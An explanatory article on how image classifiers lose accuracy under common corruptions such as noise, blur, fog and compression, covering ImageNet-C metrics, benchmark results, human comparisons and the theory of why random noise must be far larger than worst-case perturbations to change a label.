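# Accuracy Loss of Image Classifiers under Common Corruptions, and How Much Training on Synthetic Transformations Restores

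## What common corruptions are and how accuracy loss is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "fire engine". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm tunes those numbers on a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set, until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Researchers then run the network on pictures they held back from training, the test set. Accuracy is the share of test pictures the network labels correctly. The error rate is the remaining share, so 76% accuracy means 24% error.

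Studies in this field often use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two CIFAR sets contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training and 50,000 test images according to *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). In each collection, the test images resemble the training images and are about as clean, so test accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier will do on a photograph taken through fog, taken with a shaky hand, or saved at too low a quality.

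*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training classifiers with randomly distorted pictures, defines common corruptions as distortions that can happen to an image during its capture, storage or processing and that leave its content recognisable. Examples include fog, camera shake and heavy compression. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a formal description of all such distortions, so in practice researchers use a benchmark instead. Whether the content is still recognisable is judged by eye. *MNIST-C* (2019), a corrupted version of a well-known set of handwritten digits, selected corruptions that leave the digit recognisable to a person, lower the accuracy of various models, and could plausibly occur in real use.

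A worst-case (or adversarial) perturbation is a different kind of damage. There an optimiser searches, with one particular classifier in its sights, for a small change to the pixels that flips the label, and a person often cannot see the result. Fog is the same whichever classifier receives the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the standard reference, treat the contrast as one between an average and a worst case. For a classifier $f$ and a set of corruptions $C$, they define corruption robustness as

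$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left(P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right).$$

Accuracy under corruption is how often the classifier $f$ predicts the true label $y$ for a corrupted image $c(x)$, where the corruption $c$ is drawn at random and the image $x$ and its label are drawn from the ordinary data $D$. Ideally, each corruption would be drawn as often as it occurs in practice. The benchmark instead weights its corruption types equally, so its score does not predict accuracy on images from any actual camera.

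Changes of scene, style or object are also distinct from corruptions. A cartoon of a dog, for example, is an undamaged image in an unfamiliar style. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) used the term "surface variation" to separate new styles and unexpected instances of a class from corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the same work. ImageNet-R is a test set for this kind of change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as containing 30,000 cartoons, sketches and other renditions in 200 ImageNet classes.

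Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, point out that every picture in a corruption benchmark has a clean original, so researchers can attribute the drop in accuracy to the corruption alone. Artistic renditions, such as those in ImageNet-R, have no clean originals, so *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had to approximate a clean baseline with ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes.

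### ImageNet-C and the CIFAR versions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by using algorithms to corrupt ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which serve as its test set. They chose 15 types of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Types, with typical causes or effects |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (low light); shot (the discrete nature of light); impulse (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus; frosted glass; motion (a fast-moving camera); zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
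| Weather | snow; frost (ice on the lens); fog; brightness (strength of daylight) |
| Digital | contrast; elastic (stretches or squeezes small regions); pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). That makes 75 corrupted copies of the test set, or 3.75 million pictures. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C follow the same plan with 750,000 pictures each. Where possible, the algorithms add random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" picture also has some compression damage.

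In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on corrupted 32-pixel images, the size used in CIFAR, did not predict robustness on larger images. This is a reason to read CIFAR and ImageNet figures separately.

Networks evaluated on the benchmark should not be trained on its test corruptions. The 2018 version forbade training on any of the 75. The 2019 version discourages it, asks researchers to declare it if they do it, and allows other distortions such as uniform noise, along with routine cropping and mirroring. The rule exists because a network can become robust to one kind of corruption without becoming robust to corruptions in general, so training on the test corruptions would inflate its robustness score. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not improve robustness to other blurs. They supply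 four additional corruption types for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

Not all studies have followed the rule against training on the test corruptions. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) counted 18 studies that included corruptions in training, and in 10 of them the training corruptions appeared to match the test ones. More recent papers tend to state that they follow the rule. For instance, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which still reports results on ImageNet-C, reserves all its corrupted sets for testing.

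Papers that report accuracy on ImageNet-C differ in which corruption types and severities they average over. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) includes the four extra types and averages accuracy over all 19. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* uses the usual 15 but only at severity 5. The grouping of corruptions also varies slightly, as Wang and colleagues classify brightness as "digital" rather than "weather". Below, corruption accuracy means the average over 15 types and five severities unless a type or level is named.

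### What a severity level is

The benchmark's designers chose the severity settings separately for each corruption type, using parameters such as noise variance, blur radius or compression quality. Level 3 for one type is therefore not necessarily as severe as level 3 for another.

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much distortion varies between corruption types at the same severity level. They applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and compared each corrupted image with its original. One of their measures was peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel comparison in decibels where a lower value means more distortion. At level 3, PSNR was 15.8 dB for Gaussian noise, 22.2 dB for defocus blur and 26.7 dB for JPEG compression. The steps between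 levels of a single corruption type are also uneven. Elastic distortion had a PSNR of 12.8 dB at level 2 and 18.2 dB at level 5, so by this measure the higher level changed the pixels less.

Measures of image distortion can't simply replace the severity levels, because they can rank the same corruptions differently. By PSNR, the strongest JPEG compression (24.4 dB) is milder than the weakest Gaussian noise (22.3 dB). By LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the clean and corrupted images, the JPEG image is more distorted (0.416 against 0.329).

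Neither number measures how hard a corruption is for a classifier, and Becker and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Brightness has a worse PSNR than Gaussian noise at all five levels, because brightening shifts all the pixels at once. Yet AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich used as their reference, mislabelled 56.5% of brightened pictures and 88.6% of noisy ones, averaged over the levels. The COCO measurements may differ somewhat from what ImageNet photographs would give, but hardly by enough to reverse that contrast.

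Images at the highest severity level also fit the definition of a corruption less well. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. When that happens, some of the accuracy loss comes from missing information that no classifier could recover. A severity level is best read as a rank within one corruption type, and an average across types at "severity 4" is best treated as a convention.

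### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some types are simply harder than others, and a plain average of error rates lets the hard ones dominate the total. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the error of a reference network. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

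and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The division also changes what a gain is worth. One percentage point on brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, moves the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, where it is 92.3%.

A classifier can lower its mCE merely by getting better at everything, clean pictures included. To isolate the fall from clean to corrupted, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

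$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE is the average over corruption types. The original paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, which implies that the clean error is subtracted only once. Wang and colleagues include the brackets, and only the formula with brackets reproduces the published values.

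One of the two scores can improve while the other worsens. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are 18-layer and 50-layer versions of the same network design. Their results on elastic distortion are below, with errors in per cent and ratios scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Error under elastic distortion, mean of five levels | 64.6 | 58.1 | 54.9 |
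| Corruption error | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Rise from clean to distorted | 21.1 | 27.9 | 31.0 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 133 | 146 |

(The two ResNet entries in the second row are the published corruption errors multiplied by AlexNet's error, so rounding can shift the last digit of a ratio.) Going from 18 layers to 50 removes 6.3 points of error on clean pictures but only 3.2 on distorted ones. The bigger network is more accurate in both conditions but loses more accuracy when pictures are distorted. The same pattern holds more weakly over all 15 corruption types, where mCE improves from 84.7 to 76.7 while relative mCE worsens from 103.9 to 105.0.

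Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such figures that robustness "in itself" had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. That is a fair reading of the relative score, but the score favors networks with high clean error. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, compared with 76.1 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 would still be the better choice for classifying images on a foggy road.

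Researchers choose the reference network, and comparisons between papers most easily go wrong when those choices differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which makes mCE the average error. Modas and colleagues use more than one convention in a single table. Their CIFAR figures are plain average errors. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they divide by the error of their own standard model, which therefore scores 100. They state in the caption that they did the same on full ImageNet, but the standard ResNet-50 would then score 100, and it scores 76.7. Dividing its error on each corruption type by AlexNet's and averaging the results gives exactly 76.7, the value Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50. So the ImageNet column almost certainly uses AlexNet.

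The same network can score 60.8, 76.7 or 100, depending on the convention. The mCE values in the ImageNet-100 rows are not on the same scale as those in the ImageNet rows.

The same table has two apparent misprints. It lists the standard CIFAR-10 model's average error as 24.0 and its accuracy as 74.0, so the error should be 26.0. It also lists the standard ImageNet model's accuracy under corruption as 38.1%, but the results by corruption type and by severity both support 39.2%.

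### The share of lost accuracy restored

For the question of how much a training method repairs, neither mCE nor relative mCE is ideal. A more direct measure takes the standard model's loss as the whole and asks what part of it the method wins back. With $A$ for accuracy,

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{A^{\text{method}}_{\text{corrupted}}-A^{\text{standard}}_{\text{corrupted}}}{A^{\text{standard}}_{\text{clean}}-A^{\text{standard}}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

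Suppose a standard model scores 80% on clean pictures and 50% on corrupted ones, and a new training method raises the score on corrupted pictures to 65%. The loss was 30 points and the gain is 15, so the share restored is one half. A share of 1 would mean the new model does as well on corrupted pictures as the standard model does on clean ones. A negative share means the method lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures.

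Relative error would sometimes rank a worse method first. A second method that scores 70% clean and 60% corrupted is worse than the first on both counts, but its accuracy falls by only 10 points, against 15 for the first, so it has the lower relative error. Its share restored is one third, which ranks it second. The share restored doesn't count any clean accuracy a method loses, so that loss has to be reported as well.

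The share can be calculated from published accuracies alone, either for a single severity or for the average. It should be interpreted with some caution at severity 1, because the standard model has lost little accuracy there. The denominator is therefore small, and a difference of a point or two between training runs can change the share a lot.

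## How far ordinary classifiers fall as corruption grows

The baseline for measuring repair is a network with standard training, which leaves out the augmentation scheme under test. The appendix to *PRIME* gives the accuracy of four such networks at every severity. Modas and colleagues trained three of them, all ResNet-18s, for 100 passes through the training set. They took the fourth, an ImageNet ResNet-50, from RobustBench, a public collection of models. The figures are percentages, averaged over the 15 corruption types.

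| Test set | Network | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 37.2 | 27.0 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 60.6 | 49.8 | 39.8 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 39.2 |

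Even mild corruption, at severity 1, raises the ImageNet network's error from 23.9% to 39.4%. At severity 5, the network labels fewer than one in five images correctly.

| Test set | Clean to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 61.0 |
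| ImageNet | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 58.1 |

On ImageNet and ImageNet-100, accuracy falls most at the first step in severity, which accounts for about a quarter of the total drop, while on CIFAR-10 it falls most at the last step. These patterns arise partly because the benchmark's designers set the spacing between severity levels by hand.

Accuracy falls by fewer points at the end of the ImageNet rows because little accuracy remains, not because the network has stabilised. The network loses a fifth of its correct answers between clean pictures and severity 1 (15.5 points out of 76.1), but more than a third of its remaining correct answers between severities 4 and 5 (9.7 points out of 27.7).

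The choice of dataset seems to affect the loss more than the number of classes does. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 both have 100 classes, and the network tested on each is a ResNet-18. The ImageNet-100 network scores 11.3 points higher on clean images but 8.4 points lower at severity 5. Within CIFAR, going from 10 classes to 100 adds only 3 points to the total loss. The table doesn't show why accuracy falls further on ImageNet-100. Its images may be harder to recognise once corrupted, or the benchmark's settings may be harsher for large images than for CIFAR's 32-pixel ones.

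Which network degrades more also depends on whether we compare accuracy or error. At severity 5, the ImageNet network keeps only 24% of its clean accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 network keeps 60%. But the CIFAR-10 network's error grows almost ninefold, from 5.0% to 43.3%, while the ImageNet network's error grows about three and a half times.

### Losses by corruption type

The same appendix gives accuracy for each corruption type, averaged over the five severities.

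| Corruption type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.1 | 25.3 | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| Shot noise | 58.7 | 33.7 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.9 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Defocus blur | 83.2 | 60.8 | 45.6 | 38.8 |
| Glass blur | 53.3 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
| Motion blur | 76.9 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 38.7 |
| Zoom blur | 79.1 | 57.6 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
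| Snow | 83.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 32.5 |
| Frost | 79.3 | 56.2 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
| Fog | 89.0 | 62.5 | 50.5 | 45.4 |
| Brightness | 93.6 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Contrast | 76.3 | 53.2 | 42.9 | 39.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 83.9 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 45.3 |
| Pixelation | 75.1 | 50.1 | 68.0 | 44.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.9 | 52.7 | 70.6 | 53.4 |

Brightening a picture lowers the ImageNet network's accuracy by 8.1 points and impulse noise lowers it by 52.3, yet both count equally in the average of 39.2%. Defocus blur, motion blur, frost and contrast all lie within about a point of that average, but it is a poor guide for a camera whose main fault is sensor noise.

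Averages over groups of corruptions can mislead too. On ImageNet, average accuracy is 46.0% for the four weather types and 26.7% for noise. But the weather group includes brightness, which isn't really bad weather and makes the group look less harmful. Without it, the weather average drops to 38.7%.

A single average can also make a narrow improvement look broad. Suppose a training method raised accuracy on the three noise types from 26.7% to 68.0%, the network's accuracy on brightness, and left accuracy on the other corruptions unchanged. Average corruption accuracy would rise by more than 8 points, even though the network would be no better in fog or with a shaking camera.

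Brightness is the easiest corruption in all four datasets, and the three noise types are among the four hardest. The order of the rest varies. Fog lowers accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 37.5 on ImageNet-100. Elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression each lower the ImageNet-100 network's accuracy by 17 to 20 points and the ImageNet network's by 23 to 31, possibly because they mostly destroy fine detail, which matters more when a classifier must choose among 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. Modas and colleagues built ImageNet-100 by taking every tenth class in an ordering based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, which probably left fewer classes that closely resemble each other. The two networks also differ in depth and number of training images, so this explanation is a guess.

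The version of *PRIME* published at the European Conference on Computer Vision still has the two apparent misprints in its main table (the 24.0 error on CIFAR-10 and the 38.1% accuracy on ImageNet). For ImageNet, an outside check supports the 39.2% used here. Multiplying the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50 by AlexNet's error rates gives an accuracy of about 39.0%, and rounding cannot explain the difference between that and 38.1%. Measuring a method's gain on ImageNet from the main table overstates it by 1.1 points.

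### From AlexNet to ResNet

AlexNet, an older network, loses nearly as much accuracy under corruption as ResNet-50. It classifies 56.5% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and the error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich list for it imply 21.1% on corrupted ones, a loss of 35.4 points. ResNet-50 loses 36.9. Several years of work on network design raised clean accuracy by almost 20 points and corruption accuracy by about 18, so the gap between them stayed nearly the same. This matches their finding that relative robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

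The change is larger when measured as a share of clean accuracy, of which AlexNet keeps 37% under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps 52%. The finding therefore depends on measuring robustness by subtracting clean error from corrupted error, as relative mCE does.

The same paper also reports results for newer designs, which don't follow this pattern. DenseNet and ResNeXt are successors to ResNet that combine the outputs of more layers or parallel branches. Lower values are better in every column.

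| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so better clean accuracy cannot explain its robustness. The AlexNet-to-ResNet finding is best read as a historical description of one line of networks up to about 2015. It is even more outdated for models trained on huge collections of web images, whose ImageNet-C scores are now levelling off, as Li, Klein and colleagues found in *LAION-C* (2025).

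### People, and networks trained on one distortion

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of their day "decidedly subhuman". In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) directly compared people and networks on 12 kinds of distortion, most of them at eight strengths. The distortions included noise, blur and low contrast, but they were not the ImageNet-C corruptions.

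People don't naturally sort dogs into the hundred-odd breeds that ImageNet lists, so the experimenters grouped some of its classes into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then visual noise for another 200, and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The short exposure and the noise were meant to limit feedback between brain areas, because the networks process a picture in a single forward pass. The 12 experiments produced 82,880 trials in total, and most had five or six observers.

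The three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) were trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They matched people on greyscale pictures and on pictures with altered colours, but people did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while the networks' classifications became concentrated in a few, and under strong noise ResNet-152 classified almost everything as "bottle".

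The fault could lie in the networks' design or their training data. To separate the two, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the 16 categories, exposing each network to one kind of distortion at the full range of strengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent at one intermediate strength. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Distortion in the test | People | Network trained on undistorted pictures | Network trained on this distortion |
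|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Blur (low-pass filter) | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 |
| Fine detail only (high-pass filter) | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 |
| Phase noise (scrambled positions of features) | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1 | 79.4 |

An ordinary network design can thus classify heavily distorted images more accurately than people who see them for a fifth of a second, if it is trained on the same distortion. Its poor accuracy without that training was due to the training rather than the design.

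Accuracy fell sharply when the networks were tested on a different distortion from the one they were trained on. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random selection of pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person. The network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on uniform noise but 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is no better than guessing. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on salt-and-pepper noise and 10.2% on uniform noise.

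The network trained only on pictures with uniform noise classified just 8.1% of undistorted colour pictures correctly, against 96.7% for the network trained on undistorted colour pictures. This may be partly because the experimenters turned pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding the noise, so its training included no normal photographs. Including undistorted pictures in training avoids the problem.

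Training on one distortion sometimes improved accuracy on another. The network trained on blur scored 39.8% at low contrast, three times the score of the network trained on undistorted pictures, and 46.6% on phase noise, twice that network's score. In other cases, training on one distortion reduced accuracy on another. The network trained on rotated pictures scored 8.3% on blurred ones, compared with 21.1% for the network trained on undistorted pictures. A designer cannot predict from the names of two distortions whether training on one will help or hurt accuracy on the other.

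Geirhos and colleagues tested whether training on more distortions would help networks handle one they had not seen. They trained one network on every condition in the experiment except uniform noise, and another on every condition except salt-and-pepper noise. Each learned its eight training conditions well, including the other type of noise, but on the noise left out of training, the first scored 11.0% and the second 13.6%. They also trained networks on uniform noise paired with one other distortion. These did somewhat better than networks trained on a single distortion, but they had trained for twice as long, and doubling the training on uniform noise alone raised accuracy on it from 80.3% to 89.8%.

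The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that augmentation with distortions may not be enough to solve the problem. Their networks learned from a short list of fixed distortions and, with a few built-in exceptions, saw only one at a time, whereas later methods draw random transformations from much larger families and blend several into one picture. The comparison with humans has also changed, since the best models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 match or beat the best human observers on a newer set of distortions.

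The result is still strong evidence against the simplest plan, which is to list the corruptions a camera is likely to produce and train on them. A network trained that way may do very well on simulated sensor noise. But it may do little better than guess if the real sensor's noise has a different distribution, even if a person would hardly notice the difference.

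## Why random noise must be large to change a label

Strong random noise makes a network mislabel most pictures, but an optimiser that can choose the direction of the change can usually alter a label with a change hundreds of times smaller. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived the size of this gap from the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. Their result helps explain how error grows with noise strength, but much less about the effects of fog, blur or compression.

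### Distance to the boundary

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions with different labels, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. Altering the picture moves the point, and the label changes when the point crosses the boundary. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all d numbers.

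Let r be the length of the shortest alteration that changes the label, which is the distance from the picture to the boundary. Finding it means searching every direction, so r measures robustness to worst-case noise. For random noise, Fawzi and colleagues instead draw one direction at random and move along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. Between these extremes they define semi-random noise. They draw m random directions, which together span a subspace $\mathcal S$ of dimension m, and look for the shortest label-changing alteration inside it:

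$$r_{\mathcal S}=\min_{v\in\mathcal S}\|v\|_2\quad\text{such that the label of } x+v \text{ differs from the label of } x.$$

Setting m = 1 gives random noise and m = d gives the worst case. The label here is the one the network assigns to the image before noise is added, whether or not it is correct.

### The square-root law for flat boundaries

A linear classifier for two classes computes the score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and picks the class by its sign. The boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the vector $w$, so the shortest path from $x$ to the boundary runs along $w$ and has length $r=|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$.

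Now allow only alterations inside $\mathcal S$. Such an alteration can change the score only through the part of w that lies in the subspace, its projection $P_{\mathcal S}w$. The best alteration runs along that projection and has length $|f(x)|/\|P_{\mathcal S}w\|_2$. Dividing one length by the other gives

$$\frac{r_{\mathcal S}}{r}=\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|P_{\mathcal S}w\|_2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

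The approximation holds because a random subspace of dimension m captures, on average, a fraction m/d of the squared length of w. For a 224-by-224 image, noise in one random direction must be about 388 times as long as r. The factor falls to 123 when ten random directions can be combined, and to 10 when m = 0.01d, or about 1,505 directions. An optimiser searching a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can therefore still find changes that are hard to see.

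Fawzi and colleagues also bounded how far a particular draw can stray from the average. For a classifier with L classes and flat boundaries,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\le\;\frac{r_{\mathcal S}}{r}\;\le\;\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

with probability above $1-2(L+1)\delta$, where

$$\zeta_1=\left(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)^{-1},\qquad \zeta_2=\left(\max\left(\tfrac{1}{e}\delta^{2/m},\;1-\sqrt{2(1-\delta^{2/m})}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

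Neither constant depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. For 1,000 classes, m = 0.01d and a probability of 90%, the bounds are 9.2 and 10.9, close to the estimate of 10.

For a single random direction, the bounds are very loose. With two classes and δ = 0.05, they run from 0.31 to 33 times √d and hold with a probability of only 70%. Some of this looseness is unavoidable, because one random direction may align with w much more or much less closely than average. For a flat boundary between two classes, half of all random directions need noise longer than about 575r to change the label, but one in twenty needs less than about 198r. The figure of 388 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate for random noise, while the factor of 10 for m = 0.01d is a close estimate.

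### Curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues use a measure of curvature. At each point on the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R.

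Their theorem for two classes requires

$$\kappa r\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{d}.$$

Each of those balls must have a radius at least 5d/m times the picture's distance r from the boundary, and more when ζ₂ exceeds 1. That minimum is 500 times r for m = 0.01d, about 75,000 times r for m = 10, and about 750,000 times r for a single random direction. The required radius grows as the noise becomes more random because the noise must then move the picture further to cross the boundary, and the boundary can curve away more over that longer distance.

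When the condition holds, then with probability above $1-4\delta$,

$$\left(1-0.625\,\kappa r\zeta_2\tfrac{d}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{m}}\;\le\;\frac{r_{\mathcal S}}{r}\;\le\;\left(1+2.25\,\kappa r\zeta_2\tfrac{d}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{m}}.$$

At the largest curvature allowed, the brackets equal 0.875 and 1.45, so the square-root law still holds, with somewhat wider bounds. The proof replaces the boundary with a sphere that touches it at the point nearest the picture. A sphere on the far side gives the upper bound, because the picture must cross the real boundary before it can enter that sphere. Similar reasoning with a sphere on the near side gives the lower bound.

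With more than two classes, the condition applies separately to the boundary between the picture's class and each nearby class. This is because the combined boundary has sharp corners where several classes meet, even if each pairwise boundary is flat.

### Measurements on three kinds of network

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law by dividing the measured $r_{\mathcal S}$ by the predicted $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$ for each of 1,000 pictures, using a new random subspace each time. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is exact. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ratio for LeNet, a small early network, and for VGG-F and VGG-19, larger networks trained on ImageNet.

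| Network (dataset) | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

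The mean ratios lie between 1.00 and 1.10. The spread is widest for MNIST because its images have only 784 dimensions, so 1% of that number is about 8 directions, compared with 1,505 for ImageNet. A search algorithm estimated both distances, so neither is exact.

The table stops at m = 0.01d and doesn't cover a single random direction (m = 1). For that case, Fawzi and colleagues show one example, a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" after clearly visible random noise is added. They also didn't measure the curvature κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly straight except at the corners. The curvature in some of those slices met the theorem's condition for m = 0.001d, but they didn't claim that it did for m = 1.

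### Sparse, rounded and correlated noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other noise distributions. They asked how far one must scale up the noise before a fraction ε of random draws changes the label. One family they studied ranges from sparse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, to the dense noise from rounding pixel values. If w, the perpendicular to the boundary, points in a typical direction, the gap between random and worst-case noise remains of order √d across this family, with an extra factor of about √(2 ln d) for the sparsest noise.

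The result depends on w being typical. A classifier that used only one pixel value would have no such protection against dense noise, because the other values would be irrelevant and the problem would be one-dimensional.

Gaussian noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. If Σ is its covariance matrix, scaled so that the total variance is 1, the gap is of order

$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}.$$

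Noise spread evenly over all d directions must be √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change a label. This factor falls to 1 when the noise lies entirely along w. High dimension therefore protects a classifier only against noise that lies mostly outside the directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

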